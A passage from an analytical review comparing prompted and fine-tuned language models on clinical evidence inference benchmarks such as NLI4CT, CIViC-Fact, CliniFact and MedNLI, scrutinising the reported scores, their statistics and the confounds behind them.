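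The extractable match was 0.033 and the partial match 0.322. They took the low extractable match as a sign that GPT-4 had not seen the statements. They attributed the partial match to its ability to guess keywords, which is plausible, since anyone who reads "Patients in cohort 1 of the primary trial had" can guess some of what follows. They also acknowledge that this kind of test can't settle whether GPT-4 had seen the statements, since a model might have learned something from a dataset without being able to recite it. However, the organisers kept the kinds of alteration secret until testing closed, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have learned the labels of the altered statements.

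The study ends with a warning that these models' predictions, including GPT-4's, may be inaccurate and that nobody should use them in a clinical setting without human supervision. GPT-4, the most robust model in the study, still got about one altered statement in five wrong.

### How much the prompt changes the result

Teams that prompt the same model often get different scores, which suggests that the choice between prompting and fine-tuning isn't what matters most. In the 2024 contest, two teams used Google's Gemini Pro without fine-tuning it. One had an F1 of 0.75 and faithfulness of 0.83. The other, Mandal and Modi, had an F1 of 0.69 and faithfulness of 0.90.

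Mandal and Modi used a two-stage prompt. Gemini Pro first wrote out the reasoning of three imagined experts who compare notes, then answered a closing question with one word. They tried four versions of the closing question on the 200 development statements. "From your answer above, is the statement true or false?" gave an F1 of 0.656, while asking whether the context implied the hypothesis gave 0.723 with the same reasoning instructions. Some of that gap is luck, because 200 statements is a small sample, and the finished system scored 0.691 on the test set. Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues found that the order of the text matters too. They lost four points of F1 on the development set when they put the statement before the trial report instead of after it.

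The most systematic test is *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models*, the 2025 study that distilled GPT-4o-mini's reasoning into four small models. The team tested the plain instruction and the four reasoning prompts on the small models, with and without LoRA, and on GPT-4o-mini without LoRA. The scores are macro-F1 on the 500 test statements.

With the plain instruction, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.643 and the best untuned small model scored 0.589. Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4o-mini's score to 0.80, a gain of almost 16 points without any training. The best small model, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning, with 3.8 billion weights, reached 0.729 with LoRA fine-tuning and the same style of prompt. The paper describes it as within 7.1% of GPT-4o-mini, but the gap is 7.1 points, or about 9% of GPT-4o-mini's score. LoRA raised the average score by 8 to 12 points with each reasoning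 prompt but lowered it by 2 points with the plain instruction.

The headline figure from this study is that the type of prompt explains 44% of the variance in macro-F1. Jullien, Freitas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Natural Language Inference for Large Language Models*, the version that appeared at a conference in July 2026, keep it in their abstract and attribute it to prompt type alone. That overstates it. The 44% is a partial η², defined as

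partial η² = SS(prompt) / (SS(prompt) + SS(residual))

where SS is the sum of squares, the amount of variation that a factor accounts for. The choice of model and the use of LoRA drop out of the denominator, so the 44% is a share of the variation that those two leave unexplained. On the same measure the model accounts for 51% and LoRA for 36%. The three add up to 131%, so they can't be shares of one total. If the effects do not overlap much, the figures convert to ordinary shares of about 23% for the prompt, 31% for the model and 17% for LoRA, with the rest unexplained. The prompt still counted for more than fine-tuning did, but the choice of model counted for most.

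Prompts also change which mistakes a model makes. On GPT-4o-mini, self-critique had a recall of 0.890 and a precision of 0.648, while QuaSAR had 0.727 and 0.832. If these figures refer to the entailment label, as they almost certainly do, GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted about 121 of the 250 false statements with self-critique and about 37 with QuaSAR. The two prompts have similar F1 scores, 0.75 and 0.78, but this difference in wrongly accepted statements matters to a hospital worried about unsupported claims.

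Liang and Sonntag (2025), in *Advancing Biomedical Claim Verification by Using Large Language Models*, got even more out of the same model. Their prompt has four steps:

1. explain what the statement claims and what its key terms mean;
2. find the relevant data in the evidence and check each part of the statement against it;
3. draw an interim conclusion;
4. give the label.

On the 500 test statements, GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of 0.67 with a simple prompt, 0.77 with a two-step prompt and 0.86 with all four steps. GPT-3.5 rose from 0.52 to 0.75. The open models also improved, with Llama-3.1-8B, for example, rising from 0.47 to 0.67.

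They also fine-tuned the open models on GPT-4o-mini's four-step answers to the training statements. Whenever GPT-4o-mini reached the wrong label, they told it to revise its analysis until it reached the right one, so the difficult items stayed in the training data. The fine-tuned models scored between 0.76 and 0.82, and the 12- and 14-billion-weight models scored highest. All of them improved on their own prompted scores, but none matched the prompted GPT-4o-mini, which scored 0.86.

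In a third arrangement, GPT-4o-mini did only the second step, analyzing the evidence, and an untuned open model did the rest. Most of the open models then scored 0.84 or 0.85, better than after fine-tuning. This suggests that the smaller models' main weakness was reading the evidence, and that they could usually choose the right label when given a good analysis.

### Worked examples against fine-tuning

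Most of these comparisons set a large prompted model against a small fine-tuned one, so they can't separate the approach from the size of the model. Kebdi and colleagues avoided that problem by treating the same two models both ways. One was Qwen2.5-7B and the other Phi-4, which has 14 billion weights. They ran everything three times with different random seeds and report a macro-F1 on the 500 test statements, here as percentages:

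| | Qwen2.5-7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, better of two prompts | 64.6 | 73.3 |
| Two worked examples | 71.0 | 77.3 |
| Fine-tuned with LoRA, better of two prompts | 76.0 | 79.2 |

The worked examples came from the training set, one for each label. Choosing examples about the same section of the report and of the same type (one trial or a comparison of two) was the simplest method and worked best. Retrieving the most similar statements with KATE did slightly worse on Phi-4, at 75.3.

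Phi-4's best zero-shot and fine-tuned macro-F1 scores come from different prompts. With a prompt that asks for a one-word classification, fine-tuning raised the score from 73.3 to 77.5. With one that asks directly whether the premise agrees with the hypothesis, it raised the score from 71.6 to 79.2. Some answers in the 71.6 run probably weren't valid labels, because the run's accuracy was 69.1, and macro-F1 can't exceed accuracy on an evenly split test if every answer is a valid label.

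Fine-tuning clearly beat zero-shot prompting, but it is less certain whether it beat few-shot prompting, which includes worked examples. The team used McNemar's test, which counts only the statements that one system got right and the other got wrong. Fine-tuned Phi-4 was right on 56 statements that the few-shot version got wrong, while the reverse was true for 43. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time (p = 0.227). For Qwen, the split was 77 to 55 (p = 0.067).

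The team correctly concludes that the difference is not significant, but the test is too small to show that the two approaches are equally good. With 99 disagreements, the split would have to reach about 60 to 39, a gap of 4.2 points, to be significant. A true advantage of two or three points would usually go undetected. Fine-tuning came out ahead for both models, so a small advantage for fine-tuning is still the best guess.

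The fine-tuned models were also less consistent across runs. When prompted with worked examples, Phi-4 gave the same verdict in all three runs on 89.6% of the statements. After fine-tuning, it did so on 82.0%, so the verdict depended on the random seed for almost one statement in five. Qwen's consistency fell from 91.2% to 85.8%. Two hospitals could train the same model in the same way on the same data, get nearly identical F1 scores and still get different verdicts on many statements.

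The team estimates that fine-tuning Phi-4 on NLI4CT emitted 697 grams of CO₂ equivalent, and running the test about 13 grams. Both amounts are small, but fine-tuning must be repeated for every new model or change of labels.

### Which scores can be compared

The safest comparisons are between systems that one team tested in the same way. Several teams tried both approaches, and the table gives the best prompted and fine-tuned systems from five of those studies:

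| Study | Best prompted | Best fine-tuned | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jullien and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.604 | BioBERT and BioMegatron, 0.644 | Entailment F1 |
| Gema and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4, 0.775 | MistralLite-7B, 0.782 | Entailment F1 |
| *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models*, 2025 | GPT-4o-mini, 0.80 | Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 0.729 | Macro-F1 |
| Liang and Sonntag, 2025 | GPT-4o-mini, 0.86 | Mistral-12B and Phi-3-14B, 0.82 | F1, label not stated |
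| Kebdi and colleagues, 2026 | Phi-4 with two examples, 0.773 | Phi-4, 0.792 | Macro-F1 |

In both 2025 studies, the prompted model did better, but it was also a stronger model than those the teams fine-tuned. Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues and Mandal and Modi also got a higher F1 from their best prompted models than from the encoder models they fine-tuned. When Kebdi and colleagues used the same model for both approaches, fine-tuning did better. These results would make sense if the strength of the underlying model matters most, with the prompt and fine-tuning each improving the results further.

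Comparing scores within a column is riskier. Kebdi and colleagues say their fine-tuned Phi-4, at 79.2, is less than a point below the contest's best score of 80.0, but this compares a macro-F1 with an entailment F1. They also say the 80.0 came from an ensemble that needed far more computing power, but the Lisbon team's entry, which the overview's table lists as a single fine-tuned Mistral-7B, had the same score.

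The contests' top scores, 0.856 in 2023 and 0.80 in 2024, are comparable because they use the same statements and the same measure. The organisers saw the drop as a sign of how far these systems are from clinical use. It may also have happened because the 2024 teams were trying to do well on altered statements too, which the first contest didn't have. These figures don't show how the 2023 winner would have handled altered statements.

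A lead of one or two points between studies could also be due to chance, because the standard error on 500 statements is nearly two points at an accuracy of about 78%. Scores on the development set are even less reliable, because teams used it to choose their prompts.

These problems make it hard to judge the latest claim in favor of prompting. Chandrasegaran and Htait (2026), in *Enhancing Clinical Trial Analysis through Large Language Models*, compared general models, medical models and older baselines on NLI4CT. They report that general models with reasoning abilities, such as Qwen-32B, did best without fine-tuning on the task and exceeded the best earlier results. Their abstract ranks the models without giving scores, and the importance of the result depends on which earlier results they mean. Beating the 0.644 in the original dataset paper would be unremarkable by 2026, but beating 0.856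 would mean that a prompted open model had outscored every fine-tuned system from both contests. The ranking agrees with the 2025 studies, in which larger models that reasoned before answering did better.

The newest proprietary model in the table is GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model that OpenAI released in 2024. Frontier models have improved a lot since then, so prompting can probably score higher than 0.86 now. But NLI4CT may no longer be a reliable way to measure how much higher. Mandal and Modi note that the organisers made the test labels public after the 2024 contest, so a model trained since then may have had them in its training data. And if careful human readers agree with the expert labels only about 85% of the time, a model that scores well above that may partly be matching the habits of the people who wrote the labels.

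## Does the comparison come out the same on other clinical evidence?

The advantage of fine-tuning varies a lot with the kind of clinical evidence. On two datasets from 2025, one about cancer gene variants and one built from registered trials in many diseases, fine-tuned models beat prompted ones by 15 points or more. When Kebdi and colleagues matched patients to trials, a well-worded prompt came within a point of fine-tuning. On short statements about hospital notes, the best general models of 2026 are right about nine times in ten, but the researchers who measured this didn't test a fine-tuned one.

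None of these studies compared a fine-tuned model with a current frontier model that was allowed to reason before answering. Part of each gap may therefore come from how the researchers ran the tests.

### Claims about cancer gene variants

Reisle and colleagues built their dataset, CIViC-Fact, from the CIViC database. Each CIViC entry links a scientific article to a structured claim. The claim names a gene variant, a disease, a therapy where there is one, and the significance of the finding, for example that tumours with the variant respond to the drug. Experts highlighted the parts of each article that bear on its claim. The claim is the statement to check, the highlighted text is the evidence, and the labels are "supports", "refutes" and "not enough information".

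The experts produced 1,434 pairs by hand. That is a small number for training, and positive findings outnumber negative ones both in CIViC and in journals. The team therefore used software to make more pairs:

- It replaced the significance term with its opposite to create "refutes" examples. A change of this kind would turn a claim that a drug works into a claim that the tumour resists it.
- It replaced the disease with a broader or narrower one to create "not enough information" examples.
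- It paired claims with the summaries that CIViC's curators had written, and chose "not enough information" whenever it couldn't find every part of the claim in the summary.
- It invented plausible but wrong claims from the variants, diseases and drugs named in an article.

The finished dataset has 10,582 pairs, including 2,055 for testing. The three labels are almost equally common in the test set, so a system that always gave the same answer would be right about 34% of the time.

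GPT-4.1 got 74% of the test pairs right and Gemini 2.5 got 72%, both zero-shot. Open models did much worse without fine-tuning. The best, Mixtral, reached 49%, and adding one, three or six worked examples to the prompt rarely helped. Fine-tuned encoders reached 86%, and Llama 3.1 8B, an open generative model fine-tuned with a memory-saving version of LoRA, reached 89%. The 12-point gap between GPT-4.1 and the encoders is about 250 test pairs, which is too many to be due to chance.

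### What held the prompted models back

The team gave the prompted models a 100-token limit and told them to put the label first, which left almost no room to reason. GPT-4.1 doesn't reason privately before it answers, so it had to choose a label straight away. On NLI4CT, GPT-4o-mini gained almost 16 points when it could reason first. If GPT-4.1 gained half as much here, it would reach 82%, and the encoders' lead would shrink from 12 points to 4, but this is a guess because the team didn't test it.

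The 100-token limit may have hurt Gemini 2.5 more. Google designed that family of models to reason before answering, and some services count the hidden reasoning towards the output limit. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and found that scores rose almost steadily with larger reasoning budgets. Few of those benchmarks resemble entailment, but the result suggests that such a low limit hurts performance.

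To save memory, Reisle and colleagues stored each weight in 4 bits for every model they ran locally. In *Medmarks*, Warner and colleagues found that 4-bit storage consistently lowers scores, while 8-bit storage does little harm. Compression probably reduced Mixtral's accuracy somewhat, but it doesn't explain the main result, since the winning Llama also ran at 4 bits.

The fine-tuned models also learned the team's labelling conventions from their training data, which probably explains some of their lead. Software had modified or invented the claim in 1,112 of the 2,055 test pairs, and the fine-tuned models had trained on 3,574 claims of the same two kinds. They could learn, for instance, that a slightly too broad disease name means "not enough information". GPT-4.1 was given no such examples. People reviewed the labels of only 83 test pairs, and in the team's wider checks experts agreed with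 each other 77.9% of the time.

For CIViC's editors this is an advantage, but it is less useful to a clinician who doesn't share their conventions.

### When software chooses the evidence

A new claim arrives without the relevant sentences already highlighted, so the team also tested finding the evidence and judging the claim together. They split each article into 1,000-character passages, used a retrieval model to rank the passages against the claim, and gave the top five to the model that judged it. In a manual check, those five passages were good enough in 70 of 75 cases.

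With this evidence the fine-tuned Llama got 85% right, against 59% for the larger and proprietary models. The gap grew from 15 points to 26, but the test set also changed, which weakens the increase as evidence for fine-tuning. The team kept only claims that the article settles, which left 1,120 test items, so "not enough information" was never the correct answer, though the models could still give it.

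This penalises caution. In about 7% of the cases that people checked, the five passages lacked information a reader would need, so "not enough information" would have been a sensible verdict. A general model that gave it would have been marked wrong. The published accuracies don't separate cautious answers from wrong ones, so the 59% could come from a model that misreads evidence or from one that often asks for more, and a hospital would treat those two models very differently.

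### Statements made from trial registrations

*A dataset for evaluating clinical research claims in large language models* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) presents CliniFact, which was built from two-arm trials on ClinicalTrials.gov. It has 1,970 pairs from 992 trials in 20 disease categories, and each pair matches a statement with the abstract of a linked publication as evidence. Software generated the statements by filling in a template of the form "X is superior to Y in terms of Z" with the treatments, type of statistical test and primary outcome from the registry.

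The labels also came from the registry. They were based on the p-value of the primary outcome and on how each publication was linked to the trial. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatments were equal. People who register a trial list related publications and mark each one as background or as results.

- If the abstract reports results and a p-value is below 0.05, the label is "evidence".
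- If the abstract reports results and no p-value is below 0.05, the label is "inconclusive".
- If the abstract is only background, the label is "not enough information".

One statement is that a nerve block is superior to an injection around the joint for pain on the day after surgery. The average pain scores were 2.9 and 3.0, with a p-value of 0.76, so the label is "inconclusive". A trial that finds no significant difference hasn't shown that the treatments are equal, so this label is different from contradiction. Another statement is that topiramate is superior to placebo for reducing drinking days. The abstract paired with it comes from a different trial on alcohol dependence, so the label is "not enough information".

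The labelling rule uses the size of the p-value and ignores the direction of the effect, so a trial in which the new drug did significantly worse would count as "evidence" for its superiority. If a primary outcome has several analyses, one significant p-value is enough for the "evidence" label. Reviewers checked the 394 test items by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones only 80% of the time. The test set uses the corrected labels, but the training set still has the automatic ones.

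The paper's abstract reports 80.2% accuracy for BioBERT and 53.6% for Llama3-70B, an open model with 70 billion weights. Both models were fine-tuned, so these scores don't compare prompting with training. Zero-shot, Llama3-70B scored 34.3%. (The running text gives 37.3%, but the paper's results table lists that figure for the fine-tuned Llama3-8B.) The table below adds two systems that never read the evidence. Their scores are calculated from the label counts (113 "evidence", 54 "inconclusive" and 227 "not enough information").

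| System | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always "evidence" | 28.7% | 14.9% |
| Always "not enough information" | 57.6% | 24.4% |
| Llama3-70B, zero-shot | 34.3% | 21.8% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B, zero-shot | 43.4% | 30.6% |
| Meditron-70B, fine-tuned | 28.7% | 14.9% |
| Llama3-70B, fine-tuned | 53.6% | 38.1% |
| BioBERT, fine-tuned | 80.2% | 74.7% |

Zhang and colleagues report twelve results for generative models, six before training and six after, and all twelve have lower accuracy than a system that always answers "not enough information". After training, Meditron-70B scored exactly the same as a system that always answers "evidence", which was slightly worse than it scored before. Fine-tuning worked well on other datasets for generative models of 7 to 14 billion weights, so something probably went wrong with the training here.

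The zero-shot test was also harsh. The team compared the probabilities of TRUE, FALSE and NONE as the next word after the prompt and took the most probable as the verdict. The models wrote no reasoning, and a general tendency to produce one of those words would count as a judgement. The team also tested no frontier models. The results include none from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and the largest models tested were open ones with 70 billion parameters.

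BioBERT's result is more solid, but it varies by label. Its published precision and recall for the other two labels imply that it found 33 of the 54 inconclusive items and was right only 33 of the 60 times it gave that verdict. Of the 136 statements it labelled "evidence", 37 had another label. The automatic labels agree with the reviewers' labels only 80% of the time, so a system that reproduced the automatic labels perfectly would score about as well as BioBERT did. Cleaner training labels might therefore raise BioBERT's score.

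The ranking reversed on statements that the registry classes as "non-inferiority" or as "non-inferiority or equivalence". A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is no worse than an existing one by more than a set margin, and an equivalence trial tests whether two treatments differ by less than a set margin. On both types of statement, OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model that the team had fine-tuned, beat BioBERT. On the plain non-inferiority statements it had an accuracy of 87.5% and a macro-F1 of 87.3%. Seven right answers out of 8, or 14 out of 16, could give exactly those figures if the items were split evenly between two labels, so this group is probably tiny. Over the whole test set, OpenBioLLM-70B answered "evidence" about 266 times when only 113 items had that label, so the reversal is a weak sign of any skill with non-inferiority trials.

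### Deciding whether a patient can join a trial

NLI4PR, which pairs trials' eligibility criteria with patient profiles, takes the profiles from an earlier evaluation of trial-search systems. The dataset's makers rewrote them by hand in everyday language, and the test set has 1,578 cases, each in both the medical and the everyday wording. Kebdi and colleagues put the same two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4, through both approaches, as they did on NLI4CT. The scores are macro-F1 over both versions, as percentages, averaged over three runs:

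| | Qwen2.5-7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, one-word classification | 51.8 | 62.9 |
| Zero-shot, direct question about eligibility | 66.5 | 76.1 |
| Zero-shot, the same question with step-by-step reasoning | 71.3 | 66.0 |
| Two worked examples | 65.9 | 70.9 |
| Fine-tuned, best of three prompts | 76.3 | 76.9 |

A better question raised Phi-4's score by 13 points, and fine-tuning added less than one more. With about 3,150 judgements, the standard error of a score near 76% is about 0.8 points, the same size as the difference, so the two approaches are level. With the direct question, fine-tuning slightly lowered Phi-4's score, to 75.9. Training for that result emitted an estimated 2,565 grams of CO₂ equivalent, compared with 57 grams for running the test.

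The result is different for Qwen2.5-7B, whose best prompt left it five points short of its fine-tuned score. Step-by-step reasoning helped Qwen and hurt Phi-4, so a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. Fine-tuning made both models much less sensitive to prompt wording. Phi-4's scores across the three prompts span 13 points zero-shot and less than two after fine-tuning. With the one-word prompt, fine-tuning also narrowed Qwen's gap between the medical and plain-language profiles from 6.9 points to 0.5.

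Both approaches might do better than they did here. The team lacked the computing power to fine-tune on the full training data, so it used a mixture of half patient-language and half medical-language items, and none of the training examples contained reasoning. For prompting, the team chose worked examples with KATE's similarity search, because the method that had worked best on NLI4CT relies on report sections that NLI4PR doesn't have. The team also picked the best prompt by its test score, which inflates the results for both approaches. The largest model has 14 billion weights, so the study compares the two methods fairly on mid-sized models but doesn't cover frontier models.

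### Hospital notes, and languages other than English

Current general models score highest on the MedNLI dataset. Its evidence comes from the past medical history sections of notes in MIMIC-III, a database of patient records. *HealMed* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models in nine languages on 150 items from MedNLI and 150 from another dataset, BioNLI. Two medical experts checked and corrected each machine translation.

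BioNLI uses abstracts of biomedical papers. The evidence is the experimental part of the abstract, and the statement is a conclusion about a mechanism. BioNLI's makers used rules and controlled text generation to produce the false conclusions. In one item, the abstract is about whether sucralfate prevents ulcers in rats, and the false conclusion replaces sucralfate with another drug, tubastatin A. The item is labeled a contradiction. Strictly, the evidence neither supports nor contradicts the claim about tubastatin A, but BioNLI has no label for that case.

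The table shows zero-shot accuracy, in percent, for the four newest proprietary models and two open ones. Zulu was the hardest language overall.

| Model | MedNLI, English | MedNLI, Zulu | BioNLI, English | BioNLI, Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.3 | 76.7 | 79.3 | 70.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.3 | 81.3 | 72.7 | 62.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.3 | 84.7 | 78.0 | 70.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3 | 79.3 | 73.3 | 66.7 |
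| Gemma 3 27B | 88.7 | 57.3 | 66.7 | 56.0 |
| MediPhi (3.8 billion weights) | 86.0 | 38.7 | 66.7 | 52.7 |

In English, the small medical model MediPhi got one more MedNLI item right than GPT-5.4, but this doesn't show that they are equally good. With 150 items, a gap between two models has to reach about seven points before it clearly exceeds chance, and all the English MedNLI scores are within six points of each other. The models differ much more in the other languages. In Zulu, MediPhi was close to random guessing among three labels, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored less than five points below its English score.

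These scores may also understate the frontier models' performance. The prompts asked for a single capital letter with no explanation, and the output limit was 32 tokens. Warner and colleagues found that even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when asked for a short answer. The limit would cut off a paragraph before it reached the letter, which may be one reason GPT-5.4 trails.

MediPhi's result doesn't show what task-specific training would achieve, because its training was in medicine generally. MedGemma 27B, Google's medical version of Gemma 3, scored 82.0% on MedNLI in English, getting ten fewer items right than the ordinary Gemma 3 of the same size. But on Warner and colleagues' own benchmarks, medical versions almost always did better than their base models. Both findings can be true, since a model that has learned more medicine may still have no practice in telling "neutral" from "contradiction".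 Chen and colleagues didn't fine-tune any model on MedNLI or BioNLI, so their study can't show whether a specialised model would beat 91%.

The BioNLI scores are also odd because newer models barely do better than older ones. *Med-CoReasoner* (Gao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) introduced MultiMed-X, a benchmark that includes 150 BioNLI items in each of seven languages: Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. On the English originals of these items, GPT-4o from 2024 got 78.7%, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 both got 76.7%. Averaged over the seven other languages, GPT-4o got 68.6%, GPT-5.1 got 69.2% and GPT-5.2 got 68.8%.

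Frontier models improved a great deal between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, so flat scores suggest a limit in the test. Some of the automatically generated conclusions labelled false may be wrong in ways that the abstract doesn't reveal, or may even be true. Gao and colleagues also ran the reasoning models at low effort, so higher effort might still help.

The Korean scores also suggest a problem with the items. GPT-5.2 scored 64.7% in Korean and 70.0% in Swahili, although far more Korean text exists for a model to learn from. All four models that the team prompted directly scored at least eight points lower in Korean than in Japanese or Chinese. Although native experts had revised the translations, these are a more likely cause than the models' knowledge of Korean. To measure how much translation matters, Chen and colleagues scored models on the same items before and after expert revision. Revision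 raised MedNLI accuracy by 3.4 points in Chinese and 3.3 in Swahili, relative to the change in English.

Gao and colleagues also built a more elaborate prompting method on top of GPT-5.1. The model reasons separately in English and the local language, merges the medical concepts from both, and retrieves pages from a medical manual before answering. This raised the seven-language average from 69.2% to 71.9%. Retrieval is questionable for entailment because the verdict should depend on the evidence supplied, and a manual might say that a drug works when the given abstract doesn't show it. Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned smaller models on the method's output, but tested them on medical exam questions, not entailment.

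### The scores side by side

A fair comparison would give a frontier model the labelling rules, a few examples and several thousand tokens for reasoning, and test it on the same items as a model trained on clean labels. The studies so far fall short of this in different ways. All figures in the table are accuracy except those for NLI4PR, which are macro-F1.

| Task | Year | Best zero-shot score | Best fine-tuned score | Main confound |
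|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer variant claims, evidence chosen by experts (CIViC-Fact) | 2025 | GPT-4.1, 74% | Llama 3.1 8B, 89% | 100-token limit with the label first; training revealed the labelling rules |
| Cancer variant claims, evidence retrieved by software (CIViC-Fact) | 2025 | Larger and proprietary models, 59% | Llama 3.1 8B, 85% | "Not enough information" was never correct |
| Claims from trial registrations (CliniFact) | 2025 | OpenBioLLM-8B, 43.4% | BioBERT, 80.2% | No frontier model, and no room to reason |
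| Patient eligibility (NLI4PR) | 2026 | Phi-4, 76.1 | Phi-4, 76.9 | Mid-sized models only; reduced training data |
| Hospital notes in English (MedNLI) | 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, 91.3% | None tested | 150 items; single-letter answers |
| Biomedical abstracts in English (BioNLI) | 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash, 79.3% | None tested | Automatically produced false statements |
| Biomedical abstracts in seven other languages (MultiMed-X) | 2026 | GPT-5.1, 69.2% on average | None tested | Uneven translations; low reasoning effort |

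## Why does fine-tuning help on some tasks and not on others?

The effect of fine-tuning can vary widely even within one study. When Kebdi and colleagues matched patients to trials, fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B's macro-F1 by 24.5 points with one prompt and lowered Phi-4's by 0.2 points with another.

The gain from fine-tuning could depend on whether the prompt leaves out the labelling rules, how weak the model was before fine-tuning, whether it made errors in the output format, how many training examples were used, and how closely the test data resemble them. A fine-tuned model may also score well by relying on patterns in the data that have nothing to do with the evidence.

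### Labelling rules that the prompt leaves out

A general model can't follow a local rule it hasn't been given. Two examples are Reisle and colleagues' rule for over-broad disease names and Zhang and colleagues' p-value threshold. Fine-tuned models outperformed general ones by wide margins on both datasets.

HealthVer, a dataset of 14,330 pairs of health claims and PubMed evidence, may be another case. Kumar (2026) found in *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification* that GPT-5, prompted to answer with minimal reasoning, recognised only 8.8% of the supported claims. Kumar attributes this to over-cautious training, but GPT-5 may have applied a stricter standard of evidence than the annotators did. Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on 1,008 examples, had an F1 of 71.1% on supported claims, against 15.9% for GPT-5.

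Missing rules don't fully explain why fine-tuning helps on some tasks. The prompts in *CGBench* contained the detailed guidelines that experts use to review genetic evidence, yet many of the eight models still did poorly zero-shot. Better prompts helped a lot. Reasoning models were better than the others at extracting relevant evidence but worse at telling weak evidence from strong. That skill may be easier to learn from examples than from a written rule.

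For *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models*, an expert sorted the NLI4CT test statements by the kind of reasoning they need. LoRA helped most on statements that depend on the dataset's convention that missing information can count as contradiction, adding 11.7 points to the average F1. But it also added 9.6 points on simple comparisons of numbers and 9.2 on synonyms, where no special convention applies. Conventions therefore seem to explain only a small part of the gain on NLI4CT.

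### A weak starting model

Weaker models have more to gain from fine-tuning. On NLI4CT, with the one-word prompt, Phi-4 led the smaller Qwen2.5-7B by 10.4 points before fine-tuning and by 1.5 points afterwards. With the other prompt, its lead shrank from 7.0 points to 4.4.

The clearest evidence that fine-tuning can help comes from *Med-V1* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2026). Two models with three billion weights each averaged 51.1% and 51.5% accuracy on five biomedical datasets before fine-tuning, and 72.8% and 73.2% after. The large models in the study, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, averaged between 71.7% and 73.6%.

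The team built the training data in four steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini wrote two claims for each of a million PubMed articles, one that the article might support and one that it might refute.
2. A search model found the ten most relevant articles for each claim.
3. Three larger models judged the pairs and explained their verdicts, and a vote settled the label.
4. The small models trained on 1.5 million of the results.

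The small models learned from larger ones, so it makes sense that they matched large models without clearly outperforming them. The study doesn't show what the same training would do for a frontier model. It may have little room to help, because Jin and colleagues think that ambiguous claims and wrong labels limit every model's score on these datasets.

### Learning to give a usable answer

LoRA also taught small models to answer in the required format, but this can't explain the published gains on NLI4CT, because the accuracies in *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models* only make sense if they exclude invalid answers. One model's score of 49.5%, for example, would mean 247.5 correct answers on all 500 statements, but it fits 200 correct out of that model's 404 valid answers.

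Accuracy scores that leave out invalid answers can understate the benefit of fine-tuning. With the self-critique prompt, fine-tuning raised a small DeepSeek model's share of valid labels from 70.6% to 99.2%. Its published accuracy, which counts only valid labels, rose from 53.0% to 57.5%, but its correct answers rose from about 37% to 57% of all 500 statements.

Fine-tuning also helped models that had few formatting errors to fix. Llama 3.2 3B already gave valid answers 98% of the time with chain-of-thought prompting, and LoRA still raised its accuracy from 55.7% to 70.2%.

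Gains from training in one format may not carry over to another. Kebdi and colleagues trained on labels without reasoning. On patient matching, Qwen gained 24.5 points when the prompt asked for only a label, but 1.1 when it asked for step-by-step reasoning. Part of that difference arose because Qwen did much better with the reasoning prompt before training. But after training, it also scored four points lower with the reasoning prompt than with the label prompt.

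### How many examples it takes

Fine-tuning on about a thousand examples can be enough for a smaller model to beat a poorly prompted large one, though it may need many more to do the task well. On HealthVer, Mistral-7B reached a macro-F1 of 65.2% after training on 1,008 examples, compared with 53.2% for GPT-4o and 42.4% for GPT-5. Neither GPT model had a chain-of-thought prompt. The encoder BioLinkBERT scored 62.4% after the same 1,008 examples and 81.9% after all 10,590.

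NLI4CT's 1,700 training statements were too few for the encoders that Jullien and colleagues tested in 2023. BioBERT reached an F1 of 0.96 on the statements it trained on and 0.644 on new ones, so it had mostly memorised the training set.

Training settings also matter. LoRA on bare labels lowered the average score in *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models* but raised it for Kebdi and colleagues, who used 1,700 examples instead of 500 and a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) ten times higher. A failed fine-tuning run may therefore mean only that the model trained too little.

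### Scoring well without reading the evidence

A fine-tuned model can learn any pattern that predicts the labels, including accidental ones. Researchers call this shortcut learning. *UNMASK* (2026) lists two well-known shortcuts in inference datasets: words that the statement shares with the evidence, and negation.

Researchers test for shortcuts in a dataset by training a model on the statements alone, without the evidence. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) did this with SNLI, a general-purpose dataset with three balanced labels. A small encoder got 89.4% right with both texts and 61.6% with only the statement, while guessing would get 33.3%. The paper argues that 61.6% should be the baseline, since a model can reach it without doing any inference.

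Doctors' statements have the same problem. In *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain* (2018), which introduced MedNLI, a classifier that never saw the patient notes had an F1 of 61.9%. Herlihy and Rudinger explained why in *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021). Entailed statements tended to be generic versions of something specific in the note. Neutral ones often named a condition that accompanies or causes the patient's condition. Contradictions negated the note or described the patient as healthy, so a model could learn to answer "contradiction" whenever a statement says the patient is well. Herlihy and Rudinger also found that performance fell on a harder subset of the data.

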